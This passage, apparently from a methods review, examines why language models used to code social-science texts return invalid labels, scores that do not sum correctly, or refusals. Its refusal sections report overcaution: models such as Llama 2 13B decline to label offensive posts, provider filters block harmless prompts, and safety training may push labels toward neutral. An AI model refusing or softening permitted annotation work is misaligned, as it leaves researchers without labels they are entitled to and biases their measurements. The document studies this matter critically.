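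Text length doesn't explain the gap either. The protest articles have a median of 437 words, far more than the manifesto passages, yet Mistral-7B almost always complied when coding them. The manifesto task's many labels and long codebook are more likely causes, but this comparison can't separate their effects. The manifesto passages are also often sentence fragments that are hard to place in any category, which may also contribute.

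### Why 45% in one study and 9% in another?

Mishra and colleagues found far fewer invalid outputs from the same model on manifesto sentences. The rate was about 6% with the original definitions and 8.6% with reassigned ones, so reassigning the definitions can't explain the low rate. The two studies differed in sampling, number of labels, prompt and parser.

Mishra and colleagues based the 8.6% figure on the first 1,000 labeled sentences in the file, so common categories dominated, as they do in the manifestos. Halterman and Keith's 62 sentences covered 50 categories, while a random sample of that size would cover about 26, going by the category counts in their supplement. Their protest sample also included all five categories in the data, although only 2 of the 1,009 articles are labeled CARAVAN. They seem to have picked texts category by category, which gives rare categories far more weight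 than they have in the data. If Mistral-7B invents labels more often for sentences in rare categories, the 45% figure overstates the rate a researcher would see when coding whole manifestos. Neither study reports invalid outputs by category.

Mishra and colleagues' results only weakly support the explanation that shorter lists of labels are easier to follow. About 5% of Mistral-7B's outputs were invalid on political violence, which had 12 labels, and the share was only slightly higher on manifestos, which had a longer list.

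In their manifesto prompt, Mishra and colleagues tell the model twice that it is "very important" to use only the provided labels. Halterman and Keith give that instruction once, without the emphasis, in their published example, which is for political violence. They also marked the start and end of the instructions in the style of Llama 2, a different developer's model, while Mishra and colleagues used Mistral's own format. If Halterman and Keith used the same markers for all three codebooks, the markers can't be the main cause of the off-list labels for manifestos, because Mistral-7B complied almost perfectly on the other two codebooks.

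The parser could matter most. Mishra and colleagues cut off each output after 30 tokens and used a program to find the label after the word "Label:". The program may have accepted some answers with two labels, either because it took the first one or because the output ended before the second. Halterman and Keith counted such answers as failures. An invented label would fail under both methods. The parser could therefore account for much of the gap if most of the 28 noncompliant outputs contained two labels, but little of it if most contained invented labels. Halterman and Keith don't report how many there were of each.

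Separating these causes would take more tests. Running Mishra and colleagues' parser on the original 62 outputs would show how much the parser contributes. Giving the model the same 62 sentences with the shorter list, and changing nothing else, would show how much the number of labels matters.

### A missing chat template

Two studies of technical classification suggest that models return unlisted labels more because of how software passes text to the model and reads its answer than because of the model's size. Neither study uses social-science texts, so their failure rates don't apply to coding tweets or manifestos, but the same mistakes could occur there.

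During instruction tuning, developers put special markers around each turn of a conversation to show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. This pattern of markers is called a chat template. Commercial chat services and many programs for running models locally add it automatically, but a researcher who loads the weights directly and passes in plain text may leave it out. Without the marker that starts an answer, the model is more likely to treat the prompt as a document to continue.

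Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, asked models to sort six threats to 5G phone networks into six standard security categories, allowing more than one category per threat. They ran each model once per threat, always taking the most probable token, then ten more times with some randomness in the choice. The table shows how often two small Llama models gave invalid outputs.

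| Model | Coded examples in prompt | Choice of token | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | Most probable | 0% | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | Random | 0% | 40% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Four | Most probable | 0% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Four | Random | 27% | 12% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | Most probable | 17% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | Random | 10% | 27% |
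| Llama-3.2-1B | Four | Most probable | 17% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Four | Random | 70% | 17% |

*Some rates are computed from the study's scores. Each rate for the most probable token covers 6 outputs, and each rate for random choice covers 60.*

The 50% in the first row is only three outputs out of six, but the random runs support it, with 24 invalid outputs out of 60. Without coded examples, both models failed less often when they had the template. With examples and random choice, the result reversed, and the 1-billion model failed on 70% of outputs with the template. Pourhanifeh and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Overall, they conclude that templates help models keep to the requested format but don't reliably make the classifications more accurate.

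Size still seems to affect how much a model depends on the template. When the software chose the most probable token, the two general-purpose Llama models with 8 billion parameters gave no invalid outputs with or without the template. The study's definition of invalid is broader than the one used for annotation above, since it includes answers whose explanation contradicts the label.

### Reasoning text in the answer field

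Some models write out reasoning before they answer. If the software doesn't separate the two, the reasoning can end up where the parser expects a label.

Martella, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge*, tested 26 models of up to 4 billion parameters on 228 data records from sensors and city services. For each record, the model had to pick a subject and a standard data format from a list of 228 formats, and return both in JSON, a text format with named fields. The software steered the models toward valid JSON, but a valid JSON field can hold any text, including a label that is not on the list.

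With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-1.7B gave unreadable outputs for 95 of the 228 records, while the smaller Qwen3-0.6B gave none. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, another reasoning model, gave unreadable outputs for 130. Martella and colleagues attribute the high failure rates of reasoning models to reasoning text that ended up in the answer fields.

Spilled reasoning is a plausible cause of Qwen3-1.7B's failures, but comparing its failures with reasoning on and off can't confirm this. The model failed 100 times with reasoning on and 95 times with it off, which might suggest that reasoning had little effect. But the switch may not have worked for this model. Its average response time was almost the same with reasoning on (316 milliseconds) as with it off (320 milliseconds), while Qwen3-0.6B took nearly twice as long with reasoning on.

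Qwen3-0.6B's outputs were always readable, but with reasoning off, 87 of them had both fields wrong and at least one entry that wasn't on the list. Qwen3-1.7B had 11 such outputs, plus 95 that were unreadable. Counting both kinds as unusable gives totals of at least 87 for the smaller model and 106 for the larger one, a much narrower gap than when only unreadable outputs are counted.

Larger models didn't consistently produce fewer unreadable outputs in this study. Phi-3.5, a non-reasoning model with 3.8 billion parameters, did worst, failing on 190 records, sometimes only because it misspelled a field name. Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, however, invented entries became rarer with size, falling from 118 at 0.5 billion parameters to 33 at 1.5 billion and 2 at 3 billion.

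The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had no unreadable outputs and gave no answers that were not on the list. But for 186 records it chose a wrong pair from the list, usually the format for a waste container. Martella and colleagues think the model fell back on a default answer. A simpler explanation is that it copied the prompt's example of a correct output, which was the waste container.

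## Why are numerical scores harder than labels?

If a model labels comments as toxic or not toxic, it determines the boundary between the two, and the researcher can't adjust it afterward. If the model instead returns a number from 0 to 1, the researcher can choose the threshold above which a comment counts as toxic. A high threshold flags fewer harmless comments by mistake but misses more toxic ones, and a low threshold does the reverse. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026), which describes a labeling system at LinkedIn, sets the threshold by comparing scores with reference labels on a validation set.

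Scores also keep information that a label discards. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) used models' codes for whole collections of texts in regressions, and corrected them with human codes for a small sample. Using the model's probabilities instead of its top label brought the coefficients closer to those from full human coding in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Without the human sample, probabilities helped in only five of the nine.

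### What a score prompt asks for

In an early study, *"HOT" ChatGPT*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for separate probabilities that a comment was hateful, offensive and toxic. This was fairly undemanding because a comment can be all three, so the probabilities didn't have to add up to a fixed total.

Atreja and colleagues asked the model to name every class in their tasks with four, five and nine labels, and to give each class a number between 0 and 1 so that the numbers summed to 1. Their parser required only one permitted label and a total between 0.99 and 1.01. It matched numbers to labels in the order they appeared.

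The sum rule is hard to satisfy by chance. If a model picked four scores at random from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, they would sum to 1 about 2% of the time. With nine scores, the chance would be about 1 in 54,000. Models don't pick at random, but they write the scores one after another without going back, so each score limits the ones after it. A model that gives the first news frame 0.8 has only 0.2 left for the other eight.

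### Labels against scores in 2023

| Task (number of labels) | Falcon-7B | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (2) | 87.1% → 88.4% | 99.6% → 99.7% | 99.9% → 99.7% |
| Sentiment (5) | 83.2% → 40.9% | 77.0% → 92.6% | 100.0% → 98.1% |
| Rumor stance (4) | 71.9% → 16.8% | 97.4% → 74.0% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| News frames (9) | 83.3% → 19.4% | 19.1% → 22.1% | 99.9% → 88.4% |

*Compliance with label prompts → compliance with score prompts, from the preprint by Atreja and colleagues.*

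Falcon-7B lost between 42 and 64 points on the three tasks with more than two labels. GPT-3.5 lost at most 2 points, except on news frames, where it lost nearly 12. PaLM 2's small gain on news frames means little, since most of its failures there were probably refusals.

The toxicity results show that writing a number is not what makes scores harder than labels. The score prompts required only one number and set no total. Switching from a label such as "yes" to a score such as "0.8" changed compliance by no more than about 1 point for any model, including Falcon-7B.

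GPT-3.5's drop on news frames may have something to do with the prompt, which allowed "one or more" frames per headline but required the scores to sum to 1 on the grounds that there are nine classes. That doesn't follow if two frames can both apply. A headline clearly about both politics and gun control could reasonably get 0.9 for each.

The contradiction can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-3.5 complied with score prompts much more often when they included definitions. It almost never failed on label prompts, so nearly all of its failures on this task came from score prompts. The preprint's figures therefore imply that it complied with about 80% of score prompts without definitions and 97% of those with them. The prompts that add definitions usually also add a reminder to follow the instructions, so either could be responsible.

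Asking GPT-3.5 for scores instead of labels reduced its accuracy more than its compliance. When it coded news headlines for frames, its accuracy on usable outputs fell from 67% with labels to 53% with scores. If unusable outputs count as errors, accuracy fell from 67% to 47%. On rumor stance, where it almost always complied, accuracy still fell from 70% to 53%.

### Why PaLM 2 did better with scores on sentiment

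With label prompts, PaLM 2 often left out the degree of sentiment, such as the "very" in "very negative". Score prompts ask for each class's name next to its number, which seems to have led the model to use the full names more often. All the score outputs that Atreja and colleagues publish for the review about a fish out of water include "very negative".

The lenient parser also helped. It passed all four of those outputs, although only one followed the instruction to score all five grades. The other three are in practice labels with a number attached. Two give "very negative" a score of 0.99 and go straight to an explanation, and the third repeats the same grade and score several times.

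PaLM 2 produced more usable outputs for sentiment with scores than with labels, but its accuracy on those outputs was lower, at 50% compared with 58%. As a result, the share of all reviews that it coded correctly rose only from 44% with labels to 46% with scores.

### Three outputs and the sum rule

In the published examples, some outputs fail because the model's numbers don't form a valid distribution, and others fail because the parser can't read a valid one.

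| Output | Sum as written | Sum the parser finds | Answer a person could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B: six news frames at 0.8 each | 4.8 | 4.8 | None, since all six tie |
| PaLM 2: comment 0.0 0.0 0.0 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | comment |
| GPT-3.5: Support: 0%, Deny: 0%, Question: 90%, Comment: 10% | 100% | No total near 1 | question |

*The parser's sums follow from the rule that Atreja and colleagues describe.*

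Falcon-7B caused the first failure by omitting three frames and scoring each frame as if it were a separate yes-or-no question, without making the scores add up to the required total. But a more careful answer would also have failed. If the model had split its probability evenly among the six frames and rounded to two decimals, each would have received 0.17, and the total of 1.02 would have fallen outside the tolerance.

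In the second output, PaLM 2 broke the format by naming only one class. Its four numbers still sum to 1, and if they follow the order in the prompt (support, deny, question, comment), the 1.0 belongs to "comment", the class it named. The parser's matching rule lost this clear answer by pairing the only label it found with the first number, 0.0.

GPT-3.5's answer is coherent and complete, and failed only because the parser looked for decimals. Dividing by 100 would have fixed it.

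Loosening the parser carelessly could have made things worse. The output begins by mentioning "Tweet 2" and "Tweet 1". A parser that also accepted the whole numbers 0 and 1 would have taken the 1 from "Tweet 1" as the first score, the one for "support". The next two numbers it would accept are zeros, so the three scores would total exactly 1 and the output would pass with the wrong stance.

Atreja and colleagues don't report how many failures of each kind there were, but they write that models often gave every label the same score or gave scores that added up to more than 1. This suggests that the models caused much of the drop. GPT-3.5 failed on only about 54 of 13,400 stance scores, so it can't have given percentages often.

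A researcher can also rescale scores that don't add up to the required total instead of rejecting them. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well models predict survey answers, rescaled numbers that didn't sum to 1 and discarded only invalid outputs. Under that rule, Falcon-7B's scores for the six frames would become about 0.17 each and pass, but they would still be tied. Even with rescaling, Kambhatla and colleagues couldn't extract distributions for every question from some of the smaller models.

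### Valid numbers that measure badly

A score can pass the format check and still be uninformative. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked five open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to rate texts from 1 to 9. The ratings clustered on a few numbers. For example, Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign ads either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Models from the same family often agreed only moderately with each other.

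Licht and colleagues think the scores bunch because training biases models toward certain tokens. Round numbers are much more common in text than other numbers. In one large training collection, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, compared with about 1 million for 24 or 26 percent. A threshold is of little use when most scores are equal, because moving it either changes nothing or reclassifies a large block of texts at once.

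They got better measurements by reading the model's probabilities for the nine possible answers and taking a weighted average:

score = Σ (probability of each number × the number) / total probability of the nine numbers

Suppose the model gives 5 a probability of 0.1, 6 a probability of 0.5 and 7 a probability of 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 on tokens that aren't ratings. Its written answer would most likely be 6, but the probability-weighted average of the ratings is (0.5 + 3.0 + 2.1) / 0.9, or about 6.2. Two texts that both get a written 6 can therefore have different weighted scores. Weighting makes little difference when a model puts nearly all its probability on one number, as the larger Llama model tended to do.

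The LinkedIn system uses the same idea for yes-or-no questions, dividing the probability of YES by the combined probability of YES and NO. The two shares always sum to 1 because the software, not the model, computes them. This method works only if the researcher's software provides token probabilities.

### Format validity in 2026

Newer models still make more format errors with numbers than with yes-or-no answers, at least when they have to summarize many texts. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 11 models on sets of 10 to 1,000 tweets, with questions such as whether any were negative, how many were positive, or what percentage were neutral.

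| Answer requested | Lowest dataset | Highest dataset | Mean of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 93.7% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Whole number | 84.7% | 93.7% | 89.7% |
| Percentage | 77.3% | 86.8% | 83.9% |

*Share of outputs with a valid format, averaged over all models. The means are computed from the published rates.*

Each numerical score describes a set of tweets, so to answer "35%", a model has to judge every tweet, count and divide. It had at most 20 tokens for the whole response. The validity check also tested whether the number was in range, so some invalid answers may have had the right format but been out of range because of bad arithmetic. Shi and colleagues don't report validity by model, and the average covers models from the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 to GPT-5.4-Mini, so a few poor models could account for most of the failures.

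Wang and Li's study is closer to ordinary coding, because each prompt held one text and asked for a probability for every category. Their rule was also much stricter than the one from 2023, requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 within one millionth, so three scores of 0.33 would fail. They did not repair responses or retry automatically.

| Texts (categories) | Number of texts | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3-32B |
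|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences (3) | 3,581 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Social media comments (3) | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 26 |

*Number of invalid outputs.*

Across the two collections in the table, 32 of 19,743 outputs (0.16%) were invalid, whereas Falcon-7B had failed on 83% of its stance scores three years earlier. For a third collection, of 4,308 news stories about protests with four categories, Wang and Li report only that 37 stories lacked a valid output from at least one model.

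Part of the improvement may come from the settings. GPT-5.6 Luna ran with a strict JSON schema, which forces the right field names, and Qwen3-32B ran in a looser JSON mode. Neither setting normally makes the numbers sum to 1, so the models presumably did that without help from the settings. Wang and Li list no such setting for Claude Sonnet 5, which failed only twice. They didn't run separate label prompts, so their results can't show whether models still comply less often when asked for scores instead of labels. Failure rates were so low that any such difference on these two collections must be under 1 percentage point.

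Qwen3-32B's 26 failures on comments may not be arithmetic errors. The collection had 1,000 comments each from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, and the final counts imply 15 failures on Reddit, 11 on Twitter and none on YouTube. If failures were equally likely on all three platforms, the chance of none on YouTube would be less than 1 in 10,000, so something about the comments themselves probably mattered. Because the task was to identify hate speech, some of the failures could be refusals, but Wang and Li don't report the causes.

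## When do models refuse to code a text?

Social scientists who study hate speech or harassment have to put abusive text into their prompts. The model receives the instructions and the abusive post as one sequence of tokens, and it may refuse because of the words in the post instead of returning a label.

Safety training makes refusals more likely. Developers use human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests, such as "How can I kill a person?" *Please note that I'm just an AI* (Dönmez, Vu and Falenska, 2024) points out that this training can make models too sensitive to single words, so a model may also refuse to answer "How can I kill a Python program?" *OR-Bench*, a collection of 80,000 prompts for measuring such mistakes, describes this "over-refusal" as a common side effect of making models safer.

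In coding, models often make this mistake by confusing use with mention. Someone who shouts a slur uses it, while a researcher who asks whether a post containing the slur is offensive only mentions it. Dönmez and colleagues quote one refusal: "I cannot answer this question as it contains profanity and is offensive." They had asked whether the post was offensive, so the model nearly gave the right answer, but it applied the label to the question instead of the post.

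### Sixteen models and a yes-or-no question

Dönmez and colleagues tested 14 open models of 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on posts from the Social Bias Frames corpus. The corpus draws on Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. They used 4,347 posts from its test set and 182 microaggressions, which express bias more subtly. Human coders had labeled 55% of these posts offensive.

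Each model coded every post with three prompt templates, for a total of 13,587 outputs. The first template asked for "Yes" or "No", the second also asked for a brief explanation, and the third asked the model to start with "Yes, because" or "No, because". A parser then looked for phrases such as "the post is offensive". If the parser couldn't map an output to one of the two labels, Dönmez and colleagues called it an erroneous response. They sorted these responses into five groups.

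| Category | What the model did | Where it was most common |
|---|---|---|
| Yes and no | Gave both answers | The three Dolly models (3, 7 and 12 billion parameters) |
| Refusal | Declined to judge the post | Llama 2 13B (about 48% of outputs), Falcon-40B (about 5%) |
| Input repetition | Repeated the post or the prompt | Llama 2 13B (about 10%), Vicuna-33B (about 4%) |
| Hypothetical | Stated that the post was not real | Llama 2 13B |
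| Rest | Returned nothing, described the post's style, continued the post, or broke off | No single model named |

One output in the last group begins "Yes, I do play basketball", because the model continued the post instead of judging it. A parser that read only the first word would have recorded this as "offensive".

Most models gave erroneous responses less than 20% of the time, but Llama 2 13B did so close to 80% of the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each failed on a single post. GPT-3.5 failed on one that read like an instruction, asking for the content of a tweet without the sender's name. The model replied that it couldn't judge a post without knowing its content. GPT-4 failed on the first line of a joke that had no punchline, and Dönmez and colleagues think the model was right not to give a clear answer. Neither model declined to code a post because its language was too offensive.

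### Does size explain refusal?

The three Llama 2 models allow a fairer test of the effect of size than most comparisons, because they come from the same developer and generation and were tested on the same posts with the same templates in this study.

| Model | Refusals | Usable labels | Offensive posts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Few | 97% (93–100%) | 19% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48% (34–63%) | 21% (11–32%) | 16% |
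| Llama 2 70B | Few | 86% (82–92%) | 53% |

*Means over the three templates, with the range in parentheses. Usable labels are computed from the published precision and recall for the 4,347 test-set posts. The last column counts unusable outputs as misses.*

The 13-billion-parameter model refused about half the time, while the smaller and larger models in its family both refused rarely, so size alone can't explain the result. The template can't explain it either, because even with the template that produced the fewest refusals, the model refused 34% of the time, well above the rate of any other model in the study. Developers tune each size separately, and something in this model's tuning may be responsible, but Dönmez and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

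The 48% may include some outputs that were not refusals. The study's example of a refusal starts with "Please note that I'm just an AI", followed by a disclaimer of personal opinions and a promise of a neutral assessment. That assessment could well have come next. Several other published outputs stop mid-sentence, which suggests a length limit. Such a limit would make a long disclaimer look like a refusal by cutting off the answer that followed.

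Across model families, the study shows no consistent relationship between size and refusal. Falcon-40B refused in about 5% of cases and Vicuna's 13- and 33-billion-parameter models refused occasionally, while the study reports no refusals from the 7-billion model in either family. The 70-billion Llama doesn't fit this pattern of larger models refusing slightly more. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech in inoffensive language and found that refusals were largely independent of size. They depended heavily on the dataset. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the texts in one dataset and 32.5% in another, which contained many more names of social groups. Rewriting a hateful post is a different task from coding it, so these rates may not carry over to annotation.

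### When the provider blocks the text

Some refusals come from the provider's filter rather than the model, as PaLM 2's refusals on gun headlines probably did. In an example from *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), Microsoft's Azure service blocked a prompt before the model generated anything and returned an error message. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 recent models, and a filter blocked 2% of the requests in this way.

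Recent filters still block harmless material. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), which tested models on a guessing game, put up to 1,024 encyclopedia abstracts into one prompt. The service for GLM-5.3 rejected every prompt with 1,024 abstracts as potentially unsafe or sensitive, and the service for Kimi K3 rejected most of them as high risk. Smaller prompts passed. The error messages didn't identify which passage caused the rejection, and Kimi's filter sometimes passed a prompt that it blocked at other times.

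Coding texts in batches can increase the number of labels a researcher loses to a filter. Suppose one text in 1,000 triggers the filter. With one text per prompt, the researcher loses 0.1% of the labels. With 100 texts per prompt, the filter blocks about 9.5% of the prompts, and the researcher loses every label in them.

Some empty outputs are caused by token limits rather than refusals or blocks. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.3 at first returned many empty outputs because they had used up their token allowance on reasoning. A researcher who counted these as refusals would have wrongly attributed them to safety training instead of the token limit.

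### Refusal rates in recent annotation studies

Few annotation studies from 2025 and 2026 publish refusal rates, and some of those rates include other failures. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) has the widest comparison, covering 19 models in two experiments. In the first, the models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about people in short biographical texts, such as whether the person was lazy or aggressive, and only the person's name varied. In the second, they answered 16 questions about matched texts in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English.

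| Model | Answers obtained, names | Answers obtained, dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.0% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 82.0% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.8% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.5% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 80.0% |

The other 13 models answered at least 98.5% of the time in the first experiment and at least 93.5% in the second. Törnberg attributes the large gaps to safety filtering or refusals on questions about negative attributes. But the missing answers also include hedged and badly formatted ones, and refusals are not counted separately.

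Some models may have refused particular questions, whatever the text. A model that failed on 7 of the 39 questions and answered all the others would score 82.1%, almost exactly GLM-4.5-Air's rate. Failing on 4 of the 16 dialect questions would give 75%, close to Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate. Törnberg doesn't report answers by question, so this is only a guess. If it is right, these refusals differ from Llama 2's, which became more common when the post contained profanity. Asking whether a named person is lazy may be enough to cause a refusal, even if the text is mild.

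Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in two other studies, with very different results.

- Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, used it to code videos from still frames, captions and transcripts. Google's safety layer refused about 1.2% of them. Among videos found by searching for nudity, the rate was about 4.8%, so the audit undercounts the kind of content it was looking for.
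- Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, wanted it to judge how heavily chatbots had moderated their replies to sensitive statements. Gemini blocked every attempt, citing safety, while GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the same task.

Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on about 1% of the material in one study, 20% in another and all of it in a third. Researchers therefore can't assume that its refusal rate on one task will hold for a new one.

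A model's place in a company's range doesn't reliably predict refusals either. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answered far less often in Törnberg's first experiment than Claude Sonnet 4, which answered 98.5% of the time. But in *EnigmaForge* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, a content filter blocked the much stronger Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, while Haiku 4.5 had no such trouble. Fable scored at least 0.91 on the 14 puzzles that got through, so a lack of ability doesn't seem to explain the blocks.

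Researchers also have to decide what to do with refusals. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) recorded 144 refusals on a set of memes and coded them all as hateful, assuming that hateful content had triggered them. That assumption would have failed for Llama 2 13B, which refused about 63% of posts with one template. Only 55% of the posts were offensive, so it must have refused some that were not.

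### Softened and inflated labels

Llama 2 7B rarely refused, but it often gave offensive posts the milder label. With one of the three templates, it returned a usable label for nearly every post but marked only about 5 of the 4,347 posts as offensive. The human coders had marked 2,407 as offensive.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) examined such errors in three models of 7 billion parameters: Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The models coded tweets for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. For hate speech and offensive language, the paper reports the share of harmful tweets each model missed and the share of harmless tweets it flagged.

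| Task | Model | Harmful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language | Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech | Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Human coders labeled 43% of the tweets in the second task as hate speech, while Mistral labeled 75% and Qwen2.5 labeled 71%. Zephyr matched the human figure at 43.0%, but only because it missed as many hateful tweets as it wrongly flagged others, so the total alone would make it look like an excellent coder.

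All three models made opinion on abortion look more moderate than it was, which Kotte calls neutrality bias. Human coders had labeled 67.5% of the 280 tweets as against abortion. Mistral and Qwen2.5 each labeled 43.9% that way, and Zephyr labeled 27.9%. The models labeled many of the tweets they missed as "none".

In *A bias towards neutrality?*, Rogers and Zhang (2025) tried to connect neutral labels to safety training. In earlier work, they had used GPT-3.5 to code posts about the war in Ukraine from the Chinese platform Weibo, and experts had changed many of its labels from neutral to pro-Russian. They then gave the same posts to Llama 2, Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon-7B. In another study, they had already ranked these four models by how often they refused to complete sentences that invited stereotypes, such as "Why are older men". Llama 2 refused most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen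 and Falcon, and the order was the same when the models were ranked by how often they labelled the Weibo posts neutral.

Larger models also disagree about harmful content. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes) compared seven systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that the choice of system strongly affected which content was labeled hate speech.

### Safety training or ordinary error?

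The evidence that safety training made these models avoid harsh labels is weak, because they could have made the same errors by misreading the texts or interpreting the categories differently.

The matching rankings in Rogers and Zhang are suggestive, but four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so the two rankings would match by chance about 4% of the time. The differences in neutral labels were also small. Falcon readily completed offensive stereotypes, yet it labeled nearly as many posts neutral as the other models did. If safety training were the main cause of neutral labels, Falcon should have given noticeably fewer of them.

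Some of the neutral labels may have been correct under the prompt, which defined neutral posts as factual updates that don't assign blame. The experts changed one post's label from neutral to pro-Russian. GPT-3.5 summarized that post as being about Hungary refusing to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. The summary fits the prompt's definition of neutral, although the full post may have been more partisan. Other errors involved partisan labels. Falcon and Mistral labeled a story about a man who left his family for a Ukrainian refugee as pro-Ukrainian, while the experts saw it as an attempt to stigmatize refugees.

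Kotte's results also fit poorly with a general reluctance to apply harmful labels. Zephyr avoided "offensive" but not "hate speech", the more serious label. Mistral and Qwen2.5 flagged far too many tweets as hate speech, but in the offensive language task, the share of offensive tweets they missed was larger than the share of harmless tweets they wrongly flagged. All three models thus flagged tweets more readily in the hate speech task. This suggests that the cause lies in the tasks, perhaps in a gap between the everyday meaning of the labels and the human coders' definitions. The prompts named the labels without defining them.

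Kotte also tested a prompt that told the models to care about safety and avoiding harm. With this prompt, Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion fell from 43.9% to 37.1%. The safety instruction may not have caused the drop, because the estimate fell almost as far, to 38.2%, when the prompt described the model as just a text-classification function and didn't mention safety. Qwen2.5's estimate rose slightly with both prompts.

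Ordinary errors would account for part of the abortion figures. Most of the tweets were against abortion, so most errors take tweets out of that category. A coder who was right 54% of the time, and whose errors were split evenly between the two wrong labels, would also report about 44% against. But such a coder would add as many tweets to "favor" as to "none", whereas the models shifted toward "none". To reach Zephyr's 27.9%, the coder would have to be right only 23% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Zephyr clearly leaned away from "against", though it may simply have missed opposition that the tweets only implied.

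Kotte doesn't claim that safety training caused these patterns, since the three models also differ in their base model and training data. A better test would have one model code the same texts before and after safety training. If the training pushes models toward milder labels, the later version should use "neutral" or "none" more often, including on texts the earlier version labeled correctly.

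## Does size still predict failures in current models?

Models that run on a laptop now return a usable label almost every time on most coding tasks when given one text per prompt. Failures are still common on a few tasks, and can affect more than half of the texts when a researcher puts ten in one prompt. In both cases, some of the strongest commercial models have failed more often than small open ones.

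### Nine models on 34 political science tasks

In May 2026, Hilbig compared five open models with four commercial ones on 34 tasks from political science. The simplest tasks are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a tweet is about content moderation. The task with the most labels is sorting open-ended survey answers into 50 issues. Other tasks cover the tone of political ads, the type of attack in a terrorism database and stance toward Donald Trump. Most tasks have 500 texts, and each model coded all 16,425 texts once.

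Only 95 of the 147,825 outputs were unusable, or about one in 1,600. Hilbig gives only the total, but even if a single model had produced all 95 failures, it would have failed on 0.6% of its texts, whereas Falcon-7B failed on about a third of its outputs in 2023. A model could still have done badly on one task, since 95 failures on a task with 500 texts would be 19%.

These models fail so rarely that the choice between them depends mostly on how accurate their labels are. The table shows each model's mean F1, a score that falls when a model misses cases of a category or wrongly assigns it.

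| Model | Type | Mean F1 over 34 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Commercial | 0.668 |
| GPT-5.5 | Commercial | 0.660 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open, run on a laptop | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Commercial | 0.647 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Open, run on a laptop | 0.639 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Commercial | 0.632 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Open, run on a laptop | 0.629 |
| Qwen3 14B | Open, run on a laptop | 0.608 |
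| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Open, run on a laptop | 0.593 |

The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 31B is small enough that a different choice of tasks could have reversed it. Claude's lead over Gemma is also small, at 0.020, but it is less likely to be due to the choice of tasks.

Among the open models, F1 rises with size from 14 to 31 billion parameters, except that Qwen3 30B-A3B, the second largest, came last. It is a sparse model, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. By that count it is much smaller than Qwen3 14B, so its poor result is compatible with an effect of size on accuracy.

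The benchmark leaves out the cases that caused the most trouble in earlier studies. Its smallest model has 14 billion parameters, twice as many as Falcon-7B or Mistral-7B. Its manifesto task uses seven broad policy areas instead of the 142 categories that led Mistral-7B to invent labels.

### Nineteen models and two difficult tasks

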